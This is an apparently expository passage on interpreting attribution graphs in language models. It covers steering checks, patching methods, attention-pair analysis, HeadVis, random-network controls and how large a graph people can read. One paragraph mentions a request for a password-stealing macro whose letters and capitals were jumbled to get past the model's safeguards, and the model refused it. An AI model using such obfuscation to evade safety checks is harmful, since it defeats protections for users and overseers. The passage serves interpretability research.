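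A group's name can also overstate what its features have in common. The Dallas label "capital cities / say a capital city" covers two different roles, responding to capital cities and promoting their names. Shortening it to "say a capital city" would make the diagram tidier, but it would present four features with somewhat different dashboards as one definite step. If a user can't find a short name that fits every member, the group probably needs splitting.

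## Checking the reading and spotting what the graph leaves out

A finished diagram describes the replacement model, so any conclusion about the original model is still a guess. Users usually test it by steering: they change the activation of some features in the original model, run the prompt again and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts. Steering can expose a wrong path, but it can't fill in what the graph leaves out, which includes why the model attended where it did, the activity that the transcoders failed to reproduce, and the features that were inactive because other features suppressed them.

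### Steering from the graph page

Neuronpedia's graph page has supported steering since August 2025, when Lin demonstrated it on the Dallas prompt. The user picks a node or supernode, sets a strength and reads the new output.

| Change | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress "capital" | Texas |
| Suppress "Texas" | Albany |
| Add a California feature | Sacramento |

When the "capital" features are suppressed, the model still has the state but no longer names its capital. When the "Texas" features are suppressed, it still names a state capital, but the answer is Albany, New York's capital, instead of Austin. Lin writes the hypothesis as a rough chain from Dallas to Texas to capital to Austin. If the "capital" step depended on "Texas", suppressing "Texas" should have removed it too, and the model would have been unlikely to name a capital. "Albany" fits better with the hand-made diagram,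 where the "Texas" and "capital" branches are separate and meet only near the output.

The California test is the strongest of the three because the diagram predicts a specific answer, whereas nothing in it predicts Albany over any other capital. The graph had no California feature, so the user has to click "+ Add Feature", search for one, and choose a token position and a strength. Lin advises looking in the later layers, but a late feature may promote "Sacramento" directly, in which case the model would give that answer without using the "capital" step. The promoted tokens on the feature's dashboard show whether this is likely. The user could also add California while suppressing "capital", which should give "California" if the diagram is right.

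Lin considers the suppression results pretty strong evidence but not proof. Strong enough steering can change an answer for many reasons, so steering an unrelated feature by the same amount is also a useful check. If that also changes "Austin" to another capital, the "Albany" result is weak evidence.

### What steering changes inside the model

With per-layer transcoders the operation is simple. As *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes it, the software changes the feature activations from z to z′ and adds

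W_dec · (z′ − z)

to the output of the real MLP. Lowering a feature from 4 to 0 subtracts four times its decoder vector. Setting it to −4 subtracts eight times that vector, although the transcoder itself never produces a negative activation.

Researchers often need such unnatural values. Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to set features to negative multiples of their original activation before the prediction changed, and features they added often needed activations well above their normal range. They suspect that their experiments capture only part of each mechanism. In the acronym graph, reversing the single "say _A" feature had only a minor effect on the answer "DAG", and the effect became clear only when they set the feature to −5 times its original value. A large factor makes side effects more likely, though it doesn't make the explanation wrong, so anyone reporting a steering result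 should give the factor.

A cross-layer feature is harder to steer because it writes to many layers. Adding its decoder vectors one by one as the model runs can count the same effect twice, since the change in layer 2 may already cause part of the change in layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching. They calculate the changed MLP outputs once, hold the MLPs at those values up to a chosen layer, and let the later MLPs respond normally. They also freeze attention at its original pattern. The held values overwrite some or all of the further effects of the change within that range. Iterative patching includes these effects by recalculating the features inside the range, but its errors can cascade.

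The range therefore has to end late enough to include most of what the feature writes, but early enough for later layers to respond. In the acronym graph, the features for "Analytics" affect the answer mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, which are in layer 13 and later. If the graph is right, the effect of suppressing "Analytics" should level off before the range reaches layer 13 and then shrink, because the patch starts to keep the later steps from changing. Trying several ranges can test where in the model a step happens. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried many ranges and used the one with the largest effect, which probably makes their results look somewhat stronger than if they had chosen a range in advance.

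### Direct effects and knock-on effects

Suppose a graph shows a path from feature A through B and C to an output token, and B's activation falls when the user suppresses A. This does little to confirm the path, because the fall was almost bound to happen. Steering subtracts a multiple of the decoder vectors used to compute the edge from A to B, and the software reads B's activation with the same encoder vector used for that edge. If A has an activation of 4 and the edge's weight is 0.5, reversing A to −4 lowers B's input by 8 × 0.5 = 4, whether or not the original model uses B. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the result is guaranteed when the patch ends at B's layer and nearly guaranteed otherwise, as long as attention stays frozen.

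The experiment tests the explanation only from C onwards. Once the patch ends, the original MLPs take over, and nothing in the set-up forces them to turn the change in B into the predicted change in C. Similar caution applies to the output token, because some features have direct edges to it. A drop in the answer's logit is better evidence when the feature acts through several steps in the diagram.

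Ameisen and colleagues tested the addition circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku this way. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6 on the prompt for 36+59, the whole last-digit path weakened, including the "6 + 9" feature and the feature for sums ending in 5. The features for a sum of about 92, on a separate path, stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. If the model were adding the remaining digit to itself, suppressing the 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but it answered 91. The results support the separation into two paths but not this explanation of the new last digit.

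Checking for effects that should be absent is just as informative. In the Michael Jordan graph, suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the "basketball" logit but a smaller effect on the other group, as expected if the two groups act through parallel paths. If one group had mainly fed the other, suppressing the first should have weakened the second much more.

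### How often the predictions hold

These case studies cover only features that the researchers had picked out. For a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts, set each feature in each graph to zero, one at a time, and recorded how much every later feature's activation changed. They compared these changes with the graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another. The Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, averaged 0.72, where 1 means identical rankings.

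This is fairly good, but the test only measures effects on later features, not on the answer. It ignores signs, so it can't show whether the graph correctly identifies which features excite and which inhibit. It also presumably includes later features joined to the source by a direct edge, where agreement is largely automatic. A separate test measured how removing a feature affects the output. The feature's influence predicted this effect best, followed by its direct edge to the output, then its activation alone. That supports using influence to rank nodes for pruning.

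A stricter test makes the same change in the original model and in the corrected copy that the graph describes, then follows how the change spreads through each. The two start from identical activity, so any difference comes from how they respond. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. The more detailed results range from roughly 0.6 to 0.8. If the two responses have equal length, a cosine of 0.8 already implies a squared error of

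1 + 1 − 2 · 0.8 = 0.4

so at this distance the copy may be getting the size about right and only the direction wrong.

The discrepancies compound over later layers. The direction becomes less accurate gradually, but the size can be very wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation factors are the cause, since the original model rescales its activity after a change and the copy doesn't. Per-layer transcoders scored about the same on direction. They had a smaller squared error after one layer, but in the largest ones the errors then built up slightly faster.

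A step between nearby layers therefore needs less checking than a claim that an early feature determines the answer many layers later. The measurements seem at odds with how often steering experiments succeed, perhaps partly because those experiments are coarse. They usually change a whole supernode and check only whether other groups become more or less active, so success doesn't confirm the individual edge weights in the graph.

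### Comparing with an untrained network

An explanation can also look convincing when there is no learned mechanism to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper collects similar failures in AI. For example, sparse autoencoders find features that seem interpretable in transformers with random weights, and exhaustive studies of toy networks find many incompatible circuits, even in random networks.

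The paper's demonstration uses BERT, a language model, with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the network's activity for 300 sentences from film reviews could still tell positive from negative ones with some success, although the network had learned nothing about sentiment. The classifier probably succeeds because different words produce different activity even in a random network.

This implies running the same method on the same architecture with random weights as a control. For an attribution graph, researchers would have to train transcoders on the randomised model, build a graph, and label and group its features without knowing which model it came from. If the result is equally tidy, tidiness is not evidence of a mechanism. If the trained model beats all of 20 randomised ones, the p-value is 1/21, just below the usual limit of 0.05, but training 20 new sets of transcoders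 would take a lot of compute. *Dead Salmons* lists less demanding controls, such as randomising a single block of the network or shuffling labels. A user could also shuffle the dashboards among the nodes of a graph and ask a colleague to interpret it. If the colleague finds an equally good interpretation, the original one probably came more from the reader than from the graph.

The examples in *Dead Salmons* come mainly from other methods, and its recommendations exempt exploratory work that only generates hypotheses. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use their graphs to generate hypotheses. The paper's criticism applies once someone presents a diagram as the explanation.

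Comparing a trained model with a random network may not identify a single explanation, because several incompatible ones may fit the trained model equally well. Large networks often have more than one route that is sufficient to produce an answer. A user who suppresses one route may see no change because another takes over, and would then wrongly discard a real path. *Dead Salmons* proposes more targeted interventions. Swapping in activity from another input usually separates rival explanations better than removing activity does. This is another reason to run the California test, particularly since a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin is a serious rival to the path through Texas.

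### Missing attention

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the graph, edges run from "Sally" features on the earlier token directly to "say Sally" features and to the output. These edges are correct but not very useful, since they don't explain why the model attended to "Sally" and not to some other word. Presumably it did so because "Sally" came after "Aunt" the first time, but the graph can't show this because it takes the attention patterns as given.

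The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The main path in the graph leads from a feature for tokens following "(b)" to the answer "B". The step in which the model identifies 1945 as correct is missing. Ameisen and colleagues say that this limitation makes some of their graphs essentially useless.

Such a graph can look unusually good, with a few strong edges that cross from one column to another, join features for the same word, and seem to explain the answer. The completeness score can't be used to detect the omission, because it only measures where a node's input came from. A useful check is to ask whether the graph would look different if another answer were correct. If the war had ended in 1865, the path would presumably run from "(c)" to "C" in the same way. Another sign of an omission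 is a word that ought to matter but hardly appears. For example, "National" has minimal influence in the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly on attention.

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, showed how to explain these choices. Before normalisation, an attention head's score for attending from position q to position k is

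score(q, k) = x_qᵀ · W_QK · x_k

where x_q and x_k are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions and W_QK is a matrix of learned weights. Each vector is approximately a sum of feature vectors v_i multiplied by their activations a_i. Substituting these sums gives

score(q, k) = Σ a_i · a_j · (v_iᵀ · W_QK · v_j) + bias and error terms

where i runs over the features at the attending position and j over those at the attended position. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, and the interface lists the pairs by size.

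The user also needs to know which heads to examine, so Kamath and colleagues calculate head loadings, which give each head's contribution to an edge. This is impractical in an ordinary transcoder graph, because information can pass through a chain of heads between two distant features. With 32 heads per layer and the option of bypassing each layer, there are 33⁴, or more than a million, routes through just four layers. The researchers therefore switched to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. The drawback is that edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may be less reliable when the prompt changes.

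The heads that are important for predicting "Sally" attend more to names in general, and also to names of aunts and uncles in particular. They can identify "Sally" as an aunt's name because other heads copy information from "Aunt" to the next token. Kamath and colleagues removed this information only from the part of the important heads' computation that determines where they attend, and the model then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". This required changing roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When attention in the other heads was frozen, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough, which suggests that heads compensate for one another.

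In the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to a "correct answer" feature, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. The researchers supported this explanation by suppressing the feature on option B, adding it to A or C, and observing how the model's answer changed.

Sometimes the features at both ends of an edge can't fully explain the model's answer. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features behind the verdict receive input from fairly similar features on "banana", so those inputs don't explain the different answers. The difference is in which attention heads carry the signal, with one set doing so when the colour fits the fruit and another when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No".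 An ordinary graph would not show this because it adds up the contributions of all heads.

The pair lists still don't fully explain attention. How much a head attends to one token also depends on the scores of the others, so it may attend to a token mainly because the others scored low. The negative contributions are in the data, but the user has to look for them by hand.

Lin and colleagues describe a public version of these pair lists in Neuronpedia's connections panel, which covers attention features in Qwen3-1.7B and also ranks individual features. The pairs are essential because, as *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* points out, separate dictionaries for the attending and attended sides could reveal the concepts on each side but not how they interact. However, these attention features belong to a trained replacement with its own attention patterns, so the original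 heads may have attended for different reasons.

### Inspecting heads with HeadVis

A head's behaviour on one prompt may not represent what it does in general. In May 2026, Anthropic published HeadVis, which shows how a single head behaves across a large body of text. The user picks a head from a scatter plot, for example one that scores high on copying repeated sequences, and browses the texts where that head attends most strongly. Pointing at a token shows which tokens the head attends to from there, and another panel lists the feature pairs responsible for that attention.

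Anthropic used HeadVis to re-examine the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts where it was most active contained such a question. The examples included a function for classifying sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the head matched a feature for content marked as relevant with a feature for being about to produce that content, then copied it. The head seems to help the model repeat earlier material by identifying what comes next, so "answer selection" was too narrow a label. Anthropic's best guess is that this is one general behaviour, but it looked at only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to test on the rest.

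For another head, Anthropic found a testable rule. It wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. Ordinary texts fit the rule less well. In one, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written features for Zambia at that "a", so the mismatch was between two countries. Only Ivory Coast was visible in the tokens, so someone who read only the words at either end of this edge would have taken it for noise. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

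The released code doesn't let users type in their own sentences, which this experiment depended on. Anthropic doesn't maintain the code, and users have to supply the part that computes attributions. The hosted version is easier to use for browsing. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced it in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* for 37 models, with more than 36,000 head dashboards.

### Unusual prompts and error nodes

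Explaining the attention doesn't fully explain the multiple-choice answer. The "correct answer" feature seems to come from features for 1945 and for the end of World War II, but error nodes hide the inputs it receives from other tokens, so Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace it further.

Unusual text makes this much worse, because transcoders learn from ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for a password-stealing macro in which letters and capitals were jumbled to get past the model's safeguards. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, so the graph didn't show which part of the request had triggered the refusal.

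This omission is the easiest to see because the columns above the strange words contain few features, while later columns contain sensible ones, such as those for refusal, with no apparent source. The average quality of the transcoders doesn't rule out this problem. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% overall, but the error on a particular prompt can be far higher.

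Better transcoders reduce the problem slowly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs on the same 100 prompts. With 360 active features per token, its new design beat a per-layer one by 0.04 on the replacement score and by only 0.008 on completeness. The design with the second-highest replacement score had the worst reconstruction of the four, but it used 452 active features per token, which creates more paths for influence to pass through features. A higher score can therefore result from more active features, even if the transcoder is no more accurate.

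When a model refuses a jumbled request and error nodes hide how it read the words, the user can trace a plainly written version of the request and find the features that lead to refusal there. Because that graph explains a different prompt, the user then needs to suppress the same features on the jumbled one. If the refusal disappears, the two prompts probably share at least the last part of the mechanism, though the test doesn't show how the model read the jumbled words.

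### Features that stayed silent

Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps determine whether the model answers a question. Features for familiar people, or for questions with known answers, suppress "can't answer" features. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" features are inactive.

Suppose that a "can't answer" feature receives 3 from features that are active on any question and −5 from features for a famous person. Its total input is −2, so it stays inactive, and the graph omits the feature and its two edges. With an unfamiliar name, the −5 disappears and the feature becomes active. In the famous-person case, the omission doesn't leave a broken chain or many error nodes, and the completeness score may still be good. The user has to ask what else the model might have done, such as declining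 to answer, and what prevented it.

Contrasting prompts are the most practical way to find suppressed features that the graph leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues paired questions about Michael Jordan with questions about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name, and looked at the features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair. A feature that fires for Batkin but not for Jordan, such as the "can't answer" feature, may have been suppressed on the Jordan prompt. The user can add it to the Jordan graph as an extra node and see which features push its input below the threshold. The user can then test the result by steering. Weakening the features for Jordan should bring back the "can't answer" feature and make the model more likely to decline to answer.

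Two names can differ in length, nationality and frequency as well as in fame, so using several pairs makes it easier to discard features that follow one of these other differences. Choosing a pair also requires a guess about what the model might have done instead, whereas users can explore an ordinary graph without one. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more open-ended search for inactive features that would fire if just one active feature were removed. With tens of millions of inactive features to consider, they left this for future work.

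## How large a graph a person can work through

The larger the graph, the more time a person needs to read dashboards, follow edges, group features and test the result. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that its researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits they found on prompts of only tens of words. Estimates like this, from the people who build the tools, are the most direct evidence of how much of a circuit graph a person can handle. Controlled experiments on reading graphs give firmer numbers, but for simpler tasks.

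### What practitioners report

Lindsey and colleagues write that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is hard to quantify precisely, and it depends on what they found satisfying. Because they belong to the team that developed the method, a newcomer using the public tools might do worse on the same prompts. But researchers exploring a new method may choose unusually difficult prompts, in which case the figure understates the method's success on ordinary ones.

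In some of the other three-quarters, the graph doesn't contain the answer, whatever its size, because the important step happened in the attention patterns or behind error nodes. Rhyming poems are an example. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku starts the second line of a couplet, it often activates features for words that could end that line, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or the model may not have planned at all, and spending longer on those graphs wouldn't show which.

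Together, the two estimates suggest that each satisfying explanation takes about 12 hours, assuming three hours per attempt and one success in four. The true figure is lower if researchers give up early on poor graphs, and higher if the estimate of a few hours per attempt leaves out steering experiments. Lindsey and colleagues say that even in the successful cases, their discoveries capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

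Ameisen and colleagues list the graphs' complexity as a limitation. They think features have to make sense individually because a reader would otherwise have to think about all of them at once. Pruning, supernodes and the viewer reduce how much a reader has to keep in mind, but Ameisen and colleagues report that the graphs still take considerable time and effort to understand and are hard to summarize. They give no measurements, but their report deserves some weight because developers have little reason to exaggerate how hard their own tool is to use.

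When training their transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an average in the low hundreds of active features per token, partly because early trials suggested that this gave interpretable results in the viewer. The size of their graphs therefore depends on how much the researchers could read as well as on what the model was doing.

### A time budget

A rough calculation shows how quickly the hours add up. It assumes, for illustration, that a person spends two minutes reading each node's dashboard, then ten seconds looking at each of the node's five strongest inputs.

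| Nodes | Reading dashboards | Checking five inputs each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 (the features pinned in the Dallas graph) | 44 min | 18 min | 1 h 2 min |
| 55 (an acronym graph at the default threshold) | 1 h 50 min | 46 min | 2 h 36 min |
| 236 (the same graph at 0.95) | 7 h 52 min | 3 h 17 min | 11 h 9 min |

At these rates, a person can work through about 63 nodes in three hours. Anthropic's "few hours" is therefore consistent with examining dozens of features, but hardly with examining hundreds.

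The budget is too high for some nodes. Tokens and error nodes have no dashboards to interpret, and a reader who has understood one "Texas" feature will need less time for the next. Ameisen and colleagues also found that even imperfect labels were enough to reveal significant structure, so a quick look may be enough for many nodes. But the budget doesn't include time for changing labels, trying different groups, following a wrong branch or steering, and an abstract feature in a middle layer can easily take more than two minutes.

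Examining every edge in a pruned graph with 20,000 edges would take about 56 hours at ten seconds per edge. Users therefore have to rely on the software's ranking and look only at the few strongest edges, so they are likely to miss a mistake in the ranking or an effect spread over many weak edges.

Longer texts make the problem worse. If a 30-word prompt takes three hours to work through, and the time grows in proportion to the prompt's length, as the number of active features does, a 3,000-word prompt would take 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to explain a single output token. Modern models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Anthropic said that handling such texts requires improving both the method and the way people make sense of its results, perhaps with help from AI.

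### Computing, displaying and explaining

Developers who describe the size of graph a tool can handle may mean the size it can compute, the size it can display or the size a person can explain with it. By default, circuit-tracer computes graphs of up to 7,500 feature nodes, and the viewer typically displays hundreds after pruning. In the 15 human-annotated graphs that Patel and colleagues examined, the explanation covered an average of about 34 features in seven groups.

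A GPU with more memory allows a larger computation, and a wider or scrolling display can show more nodes, but the reader still has the same amount of time to study them. Grouping helps because a reader can reason about seven boxes instead of keeping 34 features in mind. However, someone has to examine the features to form the groups, so grouping makes the finished explanation easier to use but doesn't save much of the work of producing it.

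The average of 34 features isn't a measured limit either. Annotators stop when their diagram is good enough for its purpose, and some might have continued to a hundred. A diagram of that size also doesn't account for the rest of the graph. The hand-made Dallas diagram, for example, has a replacement score of 0.30.

### Experiments on reading graphs

Data visualisation researchers have studied for decades how people read node-link diagrams, which show nodes as dots or boxes and edges as lines. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018), a survey of these experiments, found that researchers rarely tested directly how large a diagram people can read. They seemed to choose graphs of a size they assumed people could manage.

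*Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective* (Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested this by showing 42 graphs to 22 people with a background in computer science. The graphs had 25 to 175 nodes and two, four or six edges per node. For each graph, participants had to find the shortest path between two orange nodes and count the nodes along it, or answer "unsure". The pictures were static, and participants weren't allowed to follow a path with the mouse.

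The table shows the smallest graphs on which participants were wrong or unsure more than half the time.

| Edges per node | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 75 | 300 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 |

Sizes increased in steps of 25 nodes, so the real turning points may be somewhat lower. With six edges per node and at least 75 nodes, about 17% of answers were correct, the same as random guessing among the six possible answers. The number of nodes people could manage halved as the graphs became denser, while the number of edges stayed between 200 and 300. This suggests the number of edges may be the better guide, although three points are too few to establish a rule.

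Yoghourdjian and colleagues also measured difficulty with a score that combined accuracy, time and the participants' own ratings. The total number of nodes, edges or crossings predicted difficulty much better than the length or straightness of the shortest path. An earlier experiment that they discuss found that path length and straightness mattered most, but its graphs had only 42 nodes and few crossings, and 93% of the answers were correct. People apparently find the path quickly in a small, sparse graph, so the path's own shape determines the difficulty, whereas they have to examine many wrong paths first when the graph is crowded.

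Both patterns apply to circuit tracing. In the full graph, removing irrelevant nodes and edges should help even if the path of interest stays the same. Once the user has moved a few dozen nodes to the subgraph pane, path length probably matters more, so the shorter paths of cross-layer transcoders become an advantage.

Participants' pupil size and most measures of their brain activity increased as the graphs became harder, then decreased on the hardest ones. Yoghourdjian and colleagues suspect that people stopped making an effort, even when they gave an answer instead of choosing "unsure". The brain recordings were noisy, so this is weak evidence. If they are right, people who have reached their limit may not report it. Someone using a circuit viewer could likewise settle for the first plausible path without noticing that they have stopped evaluating the alternatives.

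### The effect of interaction and layout

Circuit viewers highlight a node's connections when the user points at it, so tests with static pictures probably underestimate what people can do with these viewers. Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola (2004) added this kind of highlighting to their study, *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations*, because people in early trials kept losing their place and became frustrated.

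They compared node-link diagrams with adjacency matrices, which are tables with a row and a column for each node and a filled cell for each edge. The 36 participants were postgraduate students and researchers in computer science. They worked with nine random graphs of 20, 50 or 100 nodes and had up to 45 seconds for each question. The researchers defined density as

d = √(l / n²)

where l is the number of edges and n the number of nodes. Their densities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 correspond to about 400, 1,600 and 3,600 edges in a 100-node graph. The 100-node graphs in the experiment with static pictures had 200 to 600 edges, so only the two higher densities go beyond that range.

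The table gives the share of correct answers with node-link diagrams at the smallest and largest sizes, and with matrices at the largest.

| Task | Diagram, 20 nodes | Diagram, 100 nodes | Matrix, 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most connected node | 63% | 25% | 57% |
| Find an edge between two nodes | about 95% | 66% | 92% |
| Find a common neighbour | 99% | 84% | 96% |
| Find a path between two nodes | 99% | about 50% | about 50% |

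Diagrams became harder to read as graphs grew on every task, while size affected matrices less on most tasks. The detailed results for path finding are more mixed than the paper's abstract, which describes diagrams as consistently better. Diagrams were clearly better for finding paths in small and sparse graphs. The two methods did about equally well on 100-node graphs. At the highest density, averaged over all sizes, 95% of answers were correct with matrices and 85% with diagrams. Dense graphs contain many short paths, so finding a path in them is similar to looking for a direct edge.

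Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov (2017) ran a larger study, *Revisited Experimental Comparison of Node-Link and Matrix Representations*, with a graph closer in size to a pruned circuit graph. They recruited 557 people online and showed them a graph of 258 cooking ingredients, with 1,090 edges between ingredients that recipes often combine. Participants could zoom, highlight a node's edges, and point at a node to read its label. Each person did a few of the 14 tasks, using either a node-link diagram or a matrix.

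On ten tasks about connections, people with diagrams were more accurate than people with matrices on five and less accurate on two. They were better at estimating which of two pairs of nodes was closer and at finding the length of a shortest path, a task many people with matrices gave up on early. People with matrices were better at selecting all the common neighbours of two nodes, probably because they could scan two rows side by side.

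These comparisons show which display is better for a graph of 258 nodes, but not whether people can read the graph well enough with either display to understand it. On path length, an answer of four when the correct answer was five still scored 0.8, so the average score could be high even if many answers were wrong. Okoe and colleagues also tested only one graph and imposed time limits of 10 to 60 seconds on most tasks.

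Combining a matrix with a node-link diagram may work better than using either alone. *MatLink* draws links along the borders of a matrix and shows extra information about connections as the pointer moves. In an experiment on small and medium graphs, it had significant advantages over the conventional displays on most tasks, especially those that involved following paths. Circuit viewers already combine the two to some extent. The list of a selected node's inputs and outputs gives much the same information as one row and one column of a matrix, and the diagram beside it shows where the connected nodes are.

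### How far the results apply to circuit graphs

The experiments are good evidence that nobody can read a pruned circuit graph as a single picture. Such a graph has tens of thousands of edges, around a hundred times as many as the graphs on which most participants failed to find the shortest path. This conclusion hardly depends on the participants' skill or the exact layout.

These experiments are much weaker evidence about how large a graph someone can work through with a viewer. A circuit graph is easier than the test graphs because its edges all run in a known direction, its layout shows layer and token position, and the software ranks the inputs to each node, so the user doesn't have to follow lines by eye. Users also have hours rather than seconds to study it. People can explore a graph that is too large to read whole. According to Yoghourdjian and colleagues, the few experiments on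 graphs with hundreds or thousands of nodes all let participants filter or combine nodes, so that only a small part of the graph was visible at once.

But tracing a circuit is also harder than the task in these experiments, where participants knew which two nodes to connect and the question had one correct answer. Someone tracing a circuit has to decide which paths matter, when several may contribute to the answer at once and some edges are inhibitory. They also have to work out what each node means, whereas a node labeled "garlic" needs no interpretation. The limit for circuit graphs may therefore depend less on eyesight or layout than on how many uncertain interpretations a person can combine correctly.

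### A direct test

None of this evidence measures how large a circuit graph a person can understand with a viewer, or how much smaller that limit would be without one. Ameisen and colleagues evaluate their features and graphs in many ways, but they measure how simple a graph is to read by its average path length, without testing it on readers. Kim and colleagues observed experts at work, but those experts judged the labels of individual features, not the explanation of a graph.

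A suitable experiment could score understanding by having participants study a graph and then predict what the original model will answer when researchers suppress or add certain features. The researchers could check the predictions by running the model, without needing to know the true mechanism behind the answer, which nobody knows in most cases. Participants could guess some results from the labels alone. For example, anyone told that "Texas" features will be suppressed might expect the capital of a different state. A comparison group should therefore see the prompt, the answer and the labels of the changed features, but no graph. The researchers would count only the improvement over this group as understanding gained from the graph.

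The researchers could prune the graphs for the same prompts to 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 nodes. Half the participants would use the full viewer, and half would get a static picture and a folder of dashboards. Each person should see each prompt only once, since they would remember the explanation. With ten people for each combination of size and display, working two hours each, the experiment would take 200 hours of trained participants' time. This is expensive, but it costs less than training many of the transcoders that such graphs depend on.

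The scores would probably rise with size at first and then fall. A graph of 25 nodes may leave out something the reader needs, and the reader may never find it in a graph of 400. The peak would be the most useful size, and a good viewer should move it towards larger graphs. If the peak stayed at 50 nodes with both displays, the viewer would save time without helping people understand larger graphs.

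Varying the prompt length would also be important, because a longer prompt can add new steps to the explanation, not just more detail about the same ones. Two graphs with 236 nodes may therefore differ greatly in difficulty, and a limit measured on short prompts might not hold for long ones.

### Nearly three thousand addition features

Ameisen and colleagues published an interactive view that is an exception to the small graph sizes people seem able to manage. It shows 2,931 features that are prominent when their 18-layer research model adds two-digit numbers. Its edges are the fixed weights between features, so unlike an attribution graph, it isn't limited to one prompt. There are up to 4.3 million pairs of features to connect.

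At two minutes per feature, reading all the dashboards would take 98 hours. But each feature has an operand plot, and all the plots use the same grid of 10,000 sums. If someone can recognise the pattern in each plot in five seconds, reading them all would take about four hours. The plots also make edges easier to check. When a feature for numbers ending in 6 connects to one for "6 + 9", which connects to one for sums ending in 5, the three plots show why each connection makes sense. Ameisen and colleagues could interpret most edges this way.

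The features also fall into a few families. Some respond to one of the two numbers, others to a combination of the two, and others to a property of the sum. Someone who understands the "6 + 9" feature can quickly understand the "7 + 8" feature, which works the same way with other digits. The reader learns a few patterns and then looks up individual cases, so the number of features no longer determines the effort.

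The fixed weights in this view cover only direct connections within a token position, so they don't show how attention moved information about the two numbers to the equals sign. They also belong to the replacement model rather than the original model. Being able to explore 2,931 features in the view doesn't mean that anyone has understood all of them.

Most language tasks lack the listable inputs and natural order that make this possible for addition. Every two-digit addition problem can be listed, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word prompts. Because numbers are ordered, a feature for approximate sums appears as a band. A researcher could make a similar grid for facts about the 50 US states, with states on one axis and questions on the other. But a feature for southern states would look like scattered rows unless the researcher had already thought to sort the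 states by region, and the grid would cover only one wording of each question.

Without such a domain, it is also hard to know how much a label leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that broad labels such as "harmful request" or "unknown entity" combine features with different roles at different depths of the model. A seven-box diagram of a refusal may therefore seem easier to understand than addition only because no plot shows the differences within each box.

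## Automating the reading of the graph

Patel and colleagues report that a researcher needs one to two hours to annotate an attribution graph by hand, while their program annotates a small one for about five cents. Several programs from 2025 and 2026 automate labelling the features, grouping them or writing the final summary. They cover far more features than a person has time for. The hard part is checking whether their output is correct, because a group of features can be coherent without helping to explain the model's answer.

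### Grouping features by their descriptions

Patel and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5 mini, to both describe and group the features. The model first describes each feature from five example texts and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then receives the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, along with the prompt and the three most likely next tokens, and proposes named groups. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50, adding each to an existing group, starting a new group or leaving the feature ungrouped. Finally, it merges groups that mean the same thing and drops irrelevant ones. Processing a graph with about 585 features costs about 60 cents.

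The researchers used two tests to compare these groups with human-made ones on the 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one, a language model reads a group's description and has to pick the one feature description out of ten that belongs to the group. In the other, it has to pick the five texts out of ten that activate features in the group.

| Grouping | Features grouped | Groups | Finds the member | Finds the texts |
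|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Program, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Program, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

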